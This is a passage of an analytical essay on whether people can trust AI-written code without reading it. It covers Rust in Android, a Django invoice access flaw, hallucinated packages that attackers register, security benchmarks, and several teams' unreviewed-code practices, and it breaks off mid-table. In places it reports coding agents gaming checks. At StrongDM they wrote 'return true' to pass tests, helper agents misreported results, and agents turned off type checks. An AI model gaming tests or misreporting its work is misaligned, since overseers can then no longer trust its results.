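These are Google's figures about its own method, and they count only reported flaws, not those that nobody found. Google also didn't keep a comparable group of applications on the old interfaces, and better browsers or testing may have helped. Still, a fall from tens of flaws per application to about one across hundreds is too large for those explanations to account for much of it, especially since there is a clear reason why the method should work. The papers don't include figures for how much review time it saved. Presumably reviewers stopped tracing user input through these applications, but Kern doesn't report any measurements of that.

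### What happened when Android adopted Rust

Android developers have been writing more new code in Rust and less in C++, and Google has measured how long their changes take to review. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions per change | About 20% fewer |
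| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter of the rate |
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2, against roughly 1,000 for older C and C++ code |

Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Google attributes the decline to using safer languages for new code. It can't have come from rewriting everything, because most of Android's existing code was still in C and C++.

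The 0.2 figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, a buffer overflow that Google fixed before it reached a public release. With only one case, the true rate could easily be five times as high, but that would still be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. A bigger problem is that people have had many years to find flaws in the old C and C++ code, while much of the Rust is new. More flaws will probably turn up in the Rust, but it would take thousands to match the C and C++ rate.

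The 25% saving in review time is less certain. Google's charts show a clear difference only for large changes. Small and medium changes took a similar time in both languages or slightly less in Rust. Developers also chose the language for each job. If they used Rust for new components and C++ mostly for repairs to complicated old ones, the Rust changes would have been easier to review in any language. Vander Stoep suspects the improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from the team's growing experience with Rust. Time in review may also include waiting, so reviewers may not have spent 25% less time reading.

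Suppose the whole 25% came from faster reading. A team that could review 12,000 lines a week would then review 16,000. With 20,000 arriving, it would leave 4,000 unread instead of 8,000. That would help, but the same speedup would make little difference to a team whose output had risen eightfold. A team that already writes in Java or Go, which also prevent most memory errors, would gain much less from switching to Rust.

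About 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust are inside `unsafe` blocks. At 300 lines an hour, reading those 200,000 lines would take about 670 hours, while reading all the Rust code would take nearly 16,700. A reviewer looking only for memory errors could concentrate on the `unsafe` blocks and the modules around them, which make up more than 4% of the code but presumably far less than all of it.

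### Does the saving carry over to code written by agents?

A compiler applies the same rules to a person's code and an agent's. If it rejects every query that includes a user's text, neither a person nor an agent can introduce SQL injection through that interface. This might spare the reviewer even more reading on agents' code, if agents write more injection flaws than people do. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers working with coding agents, found that a security scanner flagged "vibe-coded" commits, where the agent writes essentially all the code, at 3.8 times the rate of human-only ones. But not everything a scanner flags is a real flaw, and the comparison isn't specific to safe frameworks.

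Google's results can't settle this, because they mainly concern code that people wrote. Some of the 2025 Android changes probably contained generated code, since the share of generated code across Google was about half by that autumn, but Vander Stoep doesn't report those changes separately.

The saving also depends on how often agents turn off the checks. The best evidence is about TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks whether each value is of the right type, such as a number or a piece of text. Marking a value as `any` turns off the check for that value. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving changes to types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, and people 0.24 times.

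A reviewer who searches for escape hatches therefore has 216 places to examine in 100 pull requests instead of 24. At one minute each, that takes 3.6 hours instead of 24 minutes. Agents also used more type assertions, which make the checker treat a value as a particular type without proof.

The ninefold difference may exaggerate how careless agents are. Lee and colleagues counted additions per pull request and don't report adjusting for length, so larger changes by agents could account for part of the gap. Agents also used about twice as many different advanced type features per pull request as people did, including good ones. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about two and a half times as often as it removed it.

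Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over long-term type safety. That would be a serious problem for Kern's approach, which relies on developers who don't try to defeat the checks. But counting uses of `any` doesn't show why an agent used it, and the study didn't test what happens when a developer tells the agent to avoid it.

They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. For people's pull requests, the figures were 25.3% and 2.6%. The rest, including 72% of the people's, had presumably received no decision yet. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's. On that calculation, reviewers were much more likely to turn down an agent's change, though possibly for reasons unrelated to types. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate therefore may not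 mean that reviewers let escape hatches through.

Rust might give better results, because `unsafe` is easier to spot than a stray `any` and most programs need it less, but there is little evidence. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) tested older models on translating C programs into Rust. GPT-4-Turbo reduced the number of unsafe lines from 114 to 1 in one program and from 35 to 1 in another, but some programs kept unsafe code. These were translations of existing programs, with no human translators for comparison, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would use `unsafe` in new work. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares how often agents and people use `unsafe`, or that measures how much time a safe framework saves in reviewing agents' code.

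A team can avoid some of this uncertainty by making its build reject new escape hatches. In Rust, one line at the top of a library forbids `unsafe` throughout it, and checking tools for TypeScript can reject `any`. An agent that can edit the whole repository can delete that line or relax the rule, so a person should review every change to the files that contain these settings.

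## Does a trusted library vouch for unfamiliar code built on it?

A reviewer who can rely on the build to reject unsafe queries may be tempted to trust the rest of the pull request too. The reviewer may reason that the new code is probably fine because it mostly calls a framework that thousands of companies rely on.

Most library guarantees don't show that code built on the library is correct, because they are conditional. They have the form "if P holds when the program calls this function, Q will hold when the function returns". For example, a date library returns the right date (Q) if the caller correctly specifies whether "03/04" means 3 April or 4 March (P). The caller is responsible for getting that right.

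New code built on a trusted library is correct only if the library produces its specified result whenever its preconditions are met, the code meets those preconditions at every call, and the specified result is what the users needed. The library's long record is evidence only for the first of these. If the library enforces an invariant itself, the code has no preconditions to meet, but the users may still have needed something else.

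Suppose a date library gets three dates in a million wrong, and one in ten new pages that use it gives it the wrong format or asks for the wrong date. The chance that a new page shows the right date is then

0.9 × 0.999997 = 0.8999973.

With a perfect library it would be 0.9. Nearly all the risk is in the new code, and more confidence in the library doesn't reduce that risk.

### An invoice that any customer can read

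Suppose the online shop wants customers to be able to look up their invoices, and a coding agent writes the page in Django, a web framework for Python that developers have used since 2005. The agent connects the address `/invoices/1042/` to this function:

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, number):
    invoice = get_object_or_404(Invoice, number=number)
    return render(request, "invoice.html", {"invoice": invoice})
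```

Django does a lot of work in these four lines and in the line that sets up the address.

| Line | What Django guarantees |
|---|---|
| The address, `invoices/<int:number>/` | `number` is a whole number, and any other text gets a "not found" page |
| `@login_required` | The visitor has logged in |
| `get_object_or_404(...)` | The number reaches the database as a parameter, so SQL injection is impossible here, and a missing invoice gives "not found" |
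| `render(...)` | Text from the database appears as text, so a customer name that contains a script won't run |

The agent also writes a test that logs in as Anna, requests her invoice, number 1042, and checks that the page shows the right total. The test passes.

Then another customer, Ben, logs in and types `/invoices/1042/` into his browser. He has logged in and 1042 is a whole number, so all of Django's guarantees hold, and the page shows him Anna's name, address and purchases. If the shop numbers its invoices in sequence, he can read all of them by counting. The function needed one more line before the last:

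```python
    if invoice.customer != request.user: raise Http404
```

Django couldn't have added this line because nothing in the framework records that the `customer` field determines who may read an invoice. A product review might also have a `customer` field, but anyone may read it. On an internal site where only the shop's accountants can log in, the original four lines would be correct. According to Django's documentation, its permission system has a foundation for rules about individual records, but the core framework doesn't implement them.

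Each line is correct on its own, so the reviewer can find this flaw only if she knows the shop's rule and notices that nothing in the code applies it. A second test that logs in as Ben, requests Anna's invoice and expects "not found" would make the flaw easier to find. An agent that missed the rule is unlikely to write that test.

A team worried about forgetting the check can put it somewhere every page has to go through. For example, some databases offer row-level security, which lets a developer attach a rule, such as "a customer can read only her own rows", to a table. The database applies the rule to every query, much like the enforced invariants at Google. But somebody still has to write the rule correctly and enable it.

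### A protection that was missing

Lovable sells a tool that builds web applications from a written description, often for people who can't program. In 2025 many of these applications kept their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Their pages queried the database directly from the visitor's browser, using a key that anyone could copy. This is safe if row-level security rules restrict what the key can read, but in many of the applications those rules were missing or too loose.

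In spring 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. They found that 170, about 10%, let strangers read data that should have been private. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2025-48757. Palmer had a commercial reason to publicise it, and showcased applications may not be typical, but others could check the finding by sending the same queries.

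Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in her own application. In the terms above, customers had to meet condition P. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but many customers didn't know the condition existed. Lovable had also added a security scan in April. Palmer objected that it checked whether an application had any row-level rules but not whether they were right, so a rule that let everyone read everything would pass.

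Supabase's database worked as designed in all 170 applications. A reviewer could not have relied on Supabase's good reputation to judge whether these applications were safe. She would have had to read their access rules, which might not appear in a pull request if somebody had set them through Supabase's website.

### Calls that mean something else

People misused good libraries long before agents did. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) examined 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic libraries and found at least one mistake in 88% of them. One mistake was using an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, which can reveal patterns in the original. A Java developer could get this mode by asking for "AES", a respected encryption method, and accepting the default. The program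 still ran, and its output looked scrambled, as encrypted text should.

A year earlier, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) described an even less visible mistake in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*. curl, the data-transfer tool, has a setting that makes it check whether a server's certificate belongs to the site the program is trying to reach. One of Amazon's payment libraries set it to `true`, which looks right. But the setting was a number, with 2 for the full check. The library was written in PHP, which converted `true` to 1 and so switched the check off. A reviewer who didn't consult curl's documentation would probably have approved that line, and might even have been reassured by it.

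curl's developers later changed the setting, and since 2019 the values 1 and 2 have meant the same. The same line is therefore a security hole with one version of curl and harmless with another. This is a particular problem with generated code, because models learn from examples written for many different versions. A reviewer who doesn't check which version a project uses can't always tell whether a call is right.

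Most outdated calls do less damage. In 2023, for example, the developers of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, removed a popular function for adding rows. A model trained on older code may still use it, but the program will stop with an error. An agent that runs its own code will usually then fix the call. Agents are much less likely to catch a call that still runs but does something unintended.

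### Packages that don't exist

AI-generated code may import a library that doesn't exist, because models sometimes invent plausible names. Developers install most libraries by name, as packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it isn't in the registry, or if somebody registered it only after the model's training data ended.

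Some of the later registrations may be malicious. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that an attacker can collect the package names that popular models often invent and register one of them with malicious code inside. Installation then succeeds instead of failing with an error that somebody would notice, and the reviewer sees another plausible name in the list of dependencies.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The researchers also took some of the prompts that had produced invented names and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the names came back every time. This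 repetition matters because an attacker who publishes malicious code under an invented name can reach later users only if a model gives them the same name.

Newer figures aren't obviously better, but they concern different models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. When the researchers gave the models relevant package information along with the question, the rate fell to 11.5%. Some of the eight are tiny by current standards, and one with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its 100,896 names, so the average is weak evidence about the best coding agents. The rate would also have been higher, at 32.3%, if the researchers had counted as invented the modules that come with Python itself but aren't in the registry.

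*WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked at code from real conversations with models. Newer models seemed to invent fewer packages, and the names they did invent mostly appeared only once, which makes them of little use to an attacker. Agents can also look up a package before installing it. The danger from current agents is probably smaller than the averages suggest, though none of these studies measured it. Checking is also quick, because new packages usually appear in one short file. A reviewer can look up each one's registration date and number of users.

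### How often working backends fall to an attack

These cases show that unsafe code can be built on sound libraries, but not how often this happens. In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) measured this for backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. They wrote 28 scenarios and asked models to build each one in 14 established frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Tests check whether each backend works. Security experts also wrote exploits, programs that attack the backend as a real intruder might. For example, an exploit can plant a random string in a file that the backend should never expose, then try to make the backend return that string.

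On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the backends that passed the tests, even though the frameworks were mature. The other half weren't necessarily safe, since the experts tried only certain attacks. Models also did worse with less popular frameworks, probably because their training data contained fewer examples.

The newest full set of scores comes from *AutoBaxBuilder*, by von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped create BaxBench. They used a model to generate 40 more scenarios, with their own tests and exploits, at three levels of difficulty. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025, had the best scores. The last column is calculated from the other two.

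| Scenarios | Worked | Worked and withstood the exploits | Share of working backends that exploits broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 28 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New and easy, 10 | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New and medium, 20 | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| New and hard, 10 | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The first row looks like progress from the original study's average of about half, although the row covers one leading model and that average covers many. The other rows are less encouraging. Even the easy scenarios, in which the backend serves only one address, gave a worse result than BaxBench.

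The new exploits are more thorough, which explains at least part of the gap. When von Arx and colleagues ran both sets of exploits on the same solutions to the original 28 scenarios, the new set flagged more than twice as many as insecure. They read all 71 new exploits and found only one that was unsound. The 26% is therefore probably too low. All the scores in the table exclude attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processing time, because the exploits for them often relied on limits that the task did not specify.

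Given that exclusion, it is fair to object that this kind of benchmark may be too harsh, since it fails a model for not meeting requirements nobody told it about. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a small experiment that tested the effect of telling the model. With no security reminder, a model produced 26 working backends in FastAPI, a Python framework, and 17 of them withstood the exploits. With a reminder written to match the tests, 23 out of 27 did. The framework was the same both times, so the improvement came from stating the conditions that the new code had to meet.

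The same experiment also tested a more realistic source of requirements, a general database of security rules. Of the 21 backends that worked, 18 withstood the exploits, or 86%, up from 65%. But fewer backends worked, so the number that both worked and withstood the exploits rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28 attempts, a difference that could easily be luck in a sample this small.

Models from 2026 still often write code that works but is vulnerable. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files and rebuilding a large part of the program. The instructions describe only what the code should do. Six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and withstood the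 benchmark's attacks, at 25.1% of tasks, so at least about two-thirds of its working solutions were vulnerable.

The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. A model can learn from public code that a program shouldn't paste a user's text into a command, because this is true nearly everywhere, but not who may read the shop's invoices in the earlier example.

These results don't give the rate of flaws in everyday code. Wu and colleagues chose scenarios for their difficulty and based each one on a real vulnerability, so developers had already made each mistake at least once. The study had no human comparison group. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested and also helped write the tests and instructions, though it ranked in the middle. The agents had no network access and one attempt each, whereas a real developer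 might have asked for a security check afterwards.

### When research code measures the wrong thing

Code can also meet all the conditions of the libraries it calls and still not do what the user asked. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study that sorted earlier models' errors by hand, found that conflicts with the user's request were especially common.

Somebody using the orders page will eventually notice that an order from 31 March is missing. Mistakes in research code are harder to notice because the output is often a number that nobody knew beforehand. Suppose a script trains a model to recognise spam and then calls scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, to calculate the model's accuracy. Scikit-learn calculates accuracy on whatever data it receives, so if the script passes in the emails the model trained on, the library could correctly report 99% even if the model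 does badly on new emails.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference.

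The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. One script in the agent's repository could reproduce every result. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One project tested whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It measured success mostly by counting how many of a model's words came from a list for that trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, called this measure "weak and potentially circular". If the training text for "cheerful" is full of words like "wonderful", the model will learn to write "wonderful", and code that counts the words correctly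 will give a higher count whether or not the model has become more cheerful in any broader sense.

Africa also thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits, and he noted that the results didn't hold up when the agent extended the set to ten. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised similar doubts, asking how a fixed word list could separate verbosity from topic. After reviews like this, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment.

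The other project was to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector was meant to raise an alarm when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called that "a huge leap". The agent's alternative detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

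Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M, a competing detector, when the original code was public. Using that trusted implementation would have helped here, because beating a reimplementation doesn't show that a method beats the original.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran, used standard tools and reproduced its own numbers would have found little to object to.

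Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. They rejected the papers partly for the flawed measurements, but also for other reasons, such as dense writing and a lack of new ideas. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result had many of the same problems, though this time the agent found a real dataset to test on. Some members of the team say they are sceptical of runaway AI progress. The team has published the reviews, so others can judge whether the objections were reasonable.

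### Where a familiar framework does help

Many experienced developers would say that this overstates the danger of generated code. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), the developer Simon Willison gives the example of asking Claude Code for an endpoint (an address that other programs can call) that runs a database query and returns the results. He writes that the agent is "just going to do it right" and that he no longer reviews every line of such code, even for production.

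Willison has good grounds for this. Models have been trained on a huge number of correct endpoints in popular frameworks, and he has repeatedly watched the agent get this kind of task right. A framework also makes some mistakes easier to spot. Somebody who has read a hundred Django pages will notice if `request.user` is missing where a page fetches a customer's data.

But the invoice page is also an endpoint that runs a query and returns the result. Whether an agent does it "right" depends on whether anyone has told it who may see the data. Willison has 25 years of experience and presumably mentions such rules in his instructions, or notices when they matter. He admits feeling guilty about code he doesn't review, and worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

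His view holds best for code that has to do the same thing in every application and fails visibly when it doesn't, such as code that converts a date, lays out a table or splits a long list into pages. It also holds for an endpoint that returns public data, such as the shop's opening hours, because no rule limits who may read it. His view holds much less well for code that depends on the organisation's own rules, such as permissions, prices or how long to keep records. It is also weaker for unusual frameworks and for recent versions that differ from most of the code a model learned from.

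A reviewer new to the framework isn't in the habit of expecting `request.user`, which is a serious handicap. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, most reviews went to people who already knew the code. A newcomer who does get the job should check the access rules before the syntax. For each URL that accepts an invoice number or similar identifier, she can ask who is allowed to use it and look for the line that enforces this. If she can't find one, she can ask the author for a test in which someone without permission tries to use it.

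The reviewer should check the settings next, because the Lovable applications failed there and not in their ordinary code. She needs to know which protections the framework applies by default and which ones somebody has to switch on. The framework's security documentation usually covers this in a few pages, which are a better use of an hour than the framework's source. She should also look up any package she doesn't recognise and check that the documentation matches the version in the project.

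Comparing the new page with an older one in the same codebase is often the quickest way to check it. If the pages for orders, addresses and refunds all look up records through the logged-in customer and the new invoice page doesn't, the difference stands out even to someone who has never used Django. The comparison works only if the older page is right, so the reviewer should choose one written or carefully reviewed by someone who knew the shop's rules.

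## Can generated code go unread, as most libraries do?

The shop's developers run Django and a date library without having read either, and nobody considers them careless. If they can trust thousands of lines that strangers wrote, it seems inconsistent to insist that someone read the forty lines an agent wrote.

Willison arrived at this argument through his own habits. In his May 2026 essay, he admits that he no longer reads every line and has begun to treat agents like another team at a large company. If such a team gives him a service for resizing images, he reads the documentation, resizes a few images and starts building on it. He looks at the team's code only if the service turns out to be slow or buggy.

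He isn't comfortable with this. He used to distinguish clearly between professional work with agents and "vibe coding", where someone asks for a program and never looks at the code. He thinks vibe coding is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people depend on. Now his own production work is becoming more like vibe coding. Claude Code also has no reputation to lose, unlike a human team. He calls the risk of trusting the agent more after each success the normalization of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for people getting used to breaking a safety rule when nothing bad happens.

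Another weakness in the comparison, which Willison doesn't discuss, is that the people who built the image service have read its code, even though he hasn't. If an agent writes a service and nobody opens the code, no person has read it. This difference is shrinking, since other teams and library maintainers now use agents too. That is a reason to worry about new versions of libraries, and it doesn't make the orders page any safer to leave unread.

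### What new code lacks

New code lacks most of what makes people trust a library, as the table shows for typical cases.

| | Widely used library | Another team's service | Code an agent wrote this morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of use | Years, in many programs | Months or years in one company | None |
| Who repairs it | Its maintainers | The team that built it | Whoever merged it, and she may not understand it |
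| Stability | Numbered versions that a user can stay on | Usually some warning of changes | The agent may rewrite it during its next task |
| Who would notice a fault | Thousands of users | Several other teams | The few people who use this page |

Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000. In a library that handles a million requests a day across all its users, the fault will occur about 100 times a day, and somebody will report it. If the shop's staff open the orders page 20 times a day, they will see the fault about once every 500 days, and whoever sees it may just reload the page. A year without complaints is therefore much weaker evidence that the orders page works than that the library does.

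Now that any project can look polished, Willison cares more about whether somebody has used it. He would rather have a generated tool that its author has used daily for two weeks than one that has hardly run.

Generated code can build up a track record as libraries do if it stays unchanged. Once a module has worked for six months, a team can give it a version number and forbid agents to change it without a review, which makes it more or less an internal library. But a new implementation has little history of its own, even if it does the same job.

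The legal difference in accountability is smaller than it sounds. Most open-source licences disclaim liability for faults, so a library's maintainers rarely owe their users anything. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that commercial vendors have used similar disclaimers for decades and now apply them to code that no person has looked at. A customer may have little legal protection in either case.

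In practice, unread generated code differs from an unread library in how it gets repaired. An agent can read code that fails and propose a fix, so the essay's main concern, that nobody will know why the code failed or how to fix it, is overstated. But the person who merges the fix has to judge a change to code she never understood, probably in a hurry.

### Can a model earn a record of its own?

A decent reply is that perhaps a model can earn trust on one class of task, as an electrician does. People let an experienced electrician wire a new house because of the electrician's past work, even though the new wiring has no track record. Willison trusts Claude Code with straightforward jobs on much the same basis.

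His experience is evidence, but weaker than it feels. An agent that gets 2% of such jobs wrong still has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of getting 50 in a row right. So 50 successes don't rule out a 2% fault rate, which would mean about 20 faulty changes in the next thousand. And if he hasn't read the code, he has counted any faulty changes he didn't notice as successes.

A proper record would need a class of task that the team defines in advance, a random sample of the agent's changes in that class, and someone who checks each change closely enough to find the faults. If 300 sampled changes contain no faults, the rule from the date library (3/n) puts the fault rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At eight minutes each, the reading takes 40 hours, a full week for the team of five reviewers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 changes without a fault and ten weeks of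 reading. This is a lot of work, but the team does most of it only once, and a company can divide it among many teams.

People also have to be able to recognise the class without reading the code. "A page that returns only public data" might work, but "a page that runs a query and returns the result" is too broad, because it covers both the shop's opening hours and Anna's invoice. The record also applies only to one model with one set of instructions and tools, so the team has to start sampling again when the company behind the model replaces it. It would be sensible to keep reading a small random share of changes anyway, say one in twenty. This would also help guard against the normalization of deviance, because the team would keep finding out how often it was wrong to trust the code.

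Figures of this kind are hard to find. BaxBench and similar benchmarks measure how often models fail on a type of task, but the failure rates for secure backends are far above 1%.

### Two teams that checked the running product

Some teams have stopped reading generated code, or nearly so. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an application that a small team at OpenAI built with Codex, the company's coding agent, starting in late August 2025. Five months later it had about a million lines, all written by the agent, and around 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to. (*Zero Human-Written Code*, a summary by the vendor ZenML, describes a rule of zero human reviews, which is stricter than OpenAI's own account.) Reading a million lines at 300 an hour would take about 3,300 hours, more than the three engineers who started the project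 would work in five months.

The team put its effort into other checks. Agents reviewed each change, and automated rules limited file size and set which parts of the program could depend on which others. For each change, Codex could also start its own copy of the application, click through it in a browser, read the logs and record videos showing a bug and then its fix. People chose the work, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results. Lopopolo says people's capacity to test the product then became the bottleneck.

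The engineers also still had to deal with some of the code themselves. The agent copied poor patterns from the repository, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote down their preferences as rules and had agents look for violations and make small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The team also had Codex write a replacement for a public package that limits how many operations run at once. The replacement fitted the rest of the system and had 100% test coverage. The team gave up the package's record of use but gained code that the agent could inspect and change. Tests with full coverage run every line, but they may not check every result.

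OpenAI sells Codex and is reporting on its own work. According to Lopopolo, hundreds of people inside the company had used the product, which "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but he doesn't say how often it broke. He says that nobody yet knows whether a codebase like this stays coherent over years. He also defends merging with few obstacles because corrections take little effort and waiting holds up work. That is reasonable when a chart breaks in an internal tool, but not for the invoice page, because even after the shop repairs the code, Ben will still know what he read.

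*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems. The team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team soon found that its agents took shortcuts. To pass a narrow test, an agent would write `return true`, which makes a function return "true" whatever its input.

The team's answer was to write scenarios, descriptions of what a user sets out to do from beginning to end, and to store many of them outside the codebase. An agent can't rewrite a test it has no access to. Because many of the products themselves contain AI and can behave differently each time, the team measures what it calls satisfaction:

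satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all observed runs

A model can do the judging. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, StrongDM's AI team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services that its software connects to. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that the team kept the imitations faithful by taking popular public programs written for the real services and aiming for all of them to work with the imitations.

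Those programs are an independent standard because other people wrote them for another purpose. The satisfaction score is less convincing because it counts all failures equally. A score of 99% over 10,000 runs leaves 100 failures, and the score would be the same whether ten of them gave a stranger access to the payroll folder or all 100 produced a clumsy message. Stanford Law School also objects that models of the same kind write and judge the code, so both may miss the same errors.

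Outsiders know little about how well this worked. Willison visited in October 2025 as an invited guest and was impressed by demonstrations, but McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores or defect counts. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced in March that another security company had completed its purchase of StrongDM. The buyer evidently valued StrongDM, but possibly for reasons unrelated to its unread code. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on models for each engineer, and Willison says that at around $20,000 a month he finds the idea far less interesting.

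### Two projects with known answers

Code is easier to leave unread when somebody already knows what it should produce. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser whose code he rarely reviews. When an AI assistant called Netclaw is about to run a command on a user's computer, the parser splits the command into parts. Netclaw compares the parts with patterns that the user has approved and asks for permission if they don't match.

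This is a security decision, even though the parser only describes commands. Suppose a user has approved `git pull`, which fetches the latest version of code, and the assistant tries to run `git pull; rm -r photos`, which also deletes a folder. If the parser fails to detect the second command, Netclaw may run both without asking the user.

Stannard collected thousands of commands from real Netclaw installations and removed the private details. He had to make up the commands for PowerShell, one of the two command languages. Tests compare the parser's output for each command with the expected result. The full set runs in under a minute, and every change to the parser is tested against it. If a command is too complicated to analyse, the parser is supposed to report that instead of guessing. When Netclaw gets something wrong in use, the case is added to the collection.

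Stannard calls this verification rather than testing, because it tries to be exhaustive. But nobody can list every possible command, so it is still testing, though unusually thorough. User feedback is also lopsided. Users notice when Netclaw asks an unnecessary question, because it interrupts them, but they may not notice when it fails to ask a necessary one. Stannard looks for both mistakes, but the second, which is the dangerous one, is harder to find.

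Stannard is the only source for how well it works, and he reports regressions, where a change breaks something that worked before. NuGet's *ShellSyntaxTree 0.3.5*, the parser's page in a public package registry, lists six releases between 11 and 14 August 2026. These may have been quick repairs, but they also left little time for any version to be tested in use. The page lists Netclaw as the only popular project that depends on the parser, and Stannard is holding back version 1.0 until somebody else has used it successfully. He doesn't recommend his method for most software. He says applications with user data, passwords and connections to other systems are too hard to check this way, and that developers should read most of what models write.

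The largest example is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, which is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) explains how he had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. The finished pull request added just over a million lines.

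Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite made 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. AI reviewers also compared the new code with the old.

Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" in the port, with the Zig and Rust side by side. But at 300 lines an hour, he could have read only about 79,000 lines in 11 days without sleep, or 8% of the port. Most of his confidence in the code must have come from something other than reading it.

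He reports 19 known regressions, all since repaired. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In the old code, a sanity check also added a file to the list that the development server refreshes. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of release builds, so those builds never added the file. Someone reading the two lines side by side could easily have missed that. Another regression cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, because Claude had put in a temporary value and nobody had replaced it. A comment marked the value as a stand-in, so a careful reader would have had a good chance of catching this one.

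By Sumner's count, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs by July that were still in the last Zig release. His counts suggest that the port was a clear gain, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Claude Code has run on the port since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the port was in wide use but doesn't show how often it failed.

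Sumner and four colleagues announced Bun's first stable release in Rust on 20 August, in *Bun 1.4* (2026). They claim up to 35% lower memory use and more than 2,900 fixed issues, but these figures cover all changes since version 1.3, including a new way of managing memory, so not all of the improvement comes from the port.

### Reading the tests or the specification instead

All four projects needed some way to tell right output from wrong that didn't depend on the new code.

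| Project | What decided whether output was right | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's application | Acceptance criteria and people using the product | Requirements that nobody had written down |
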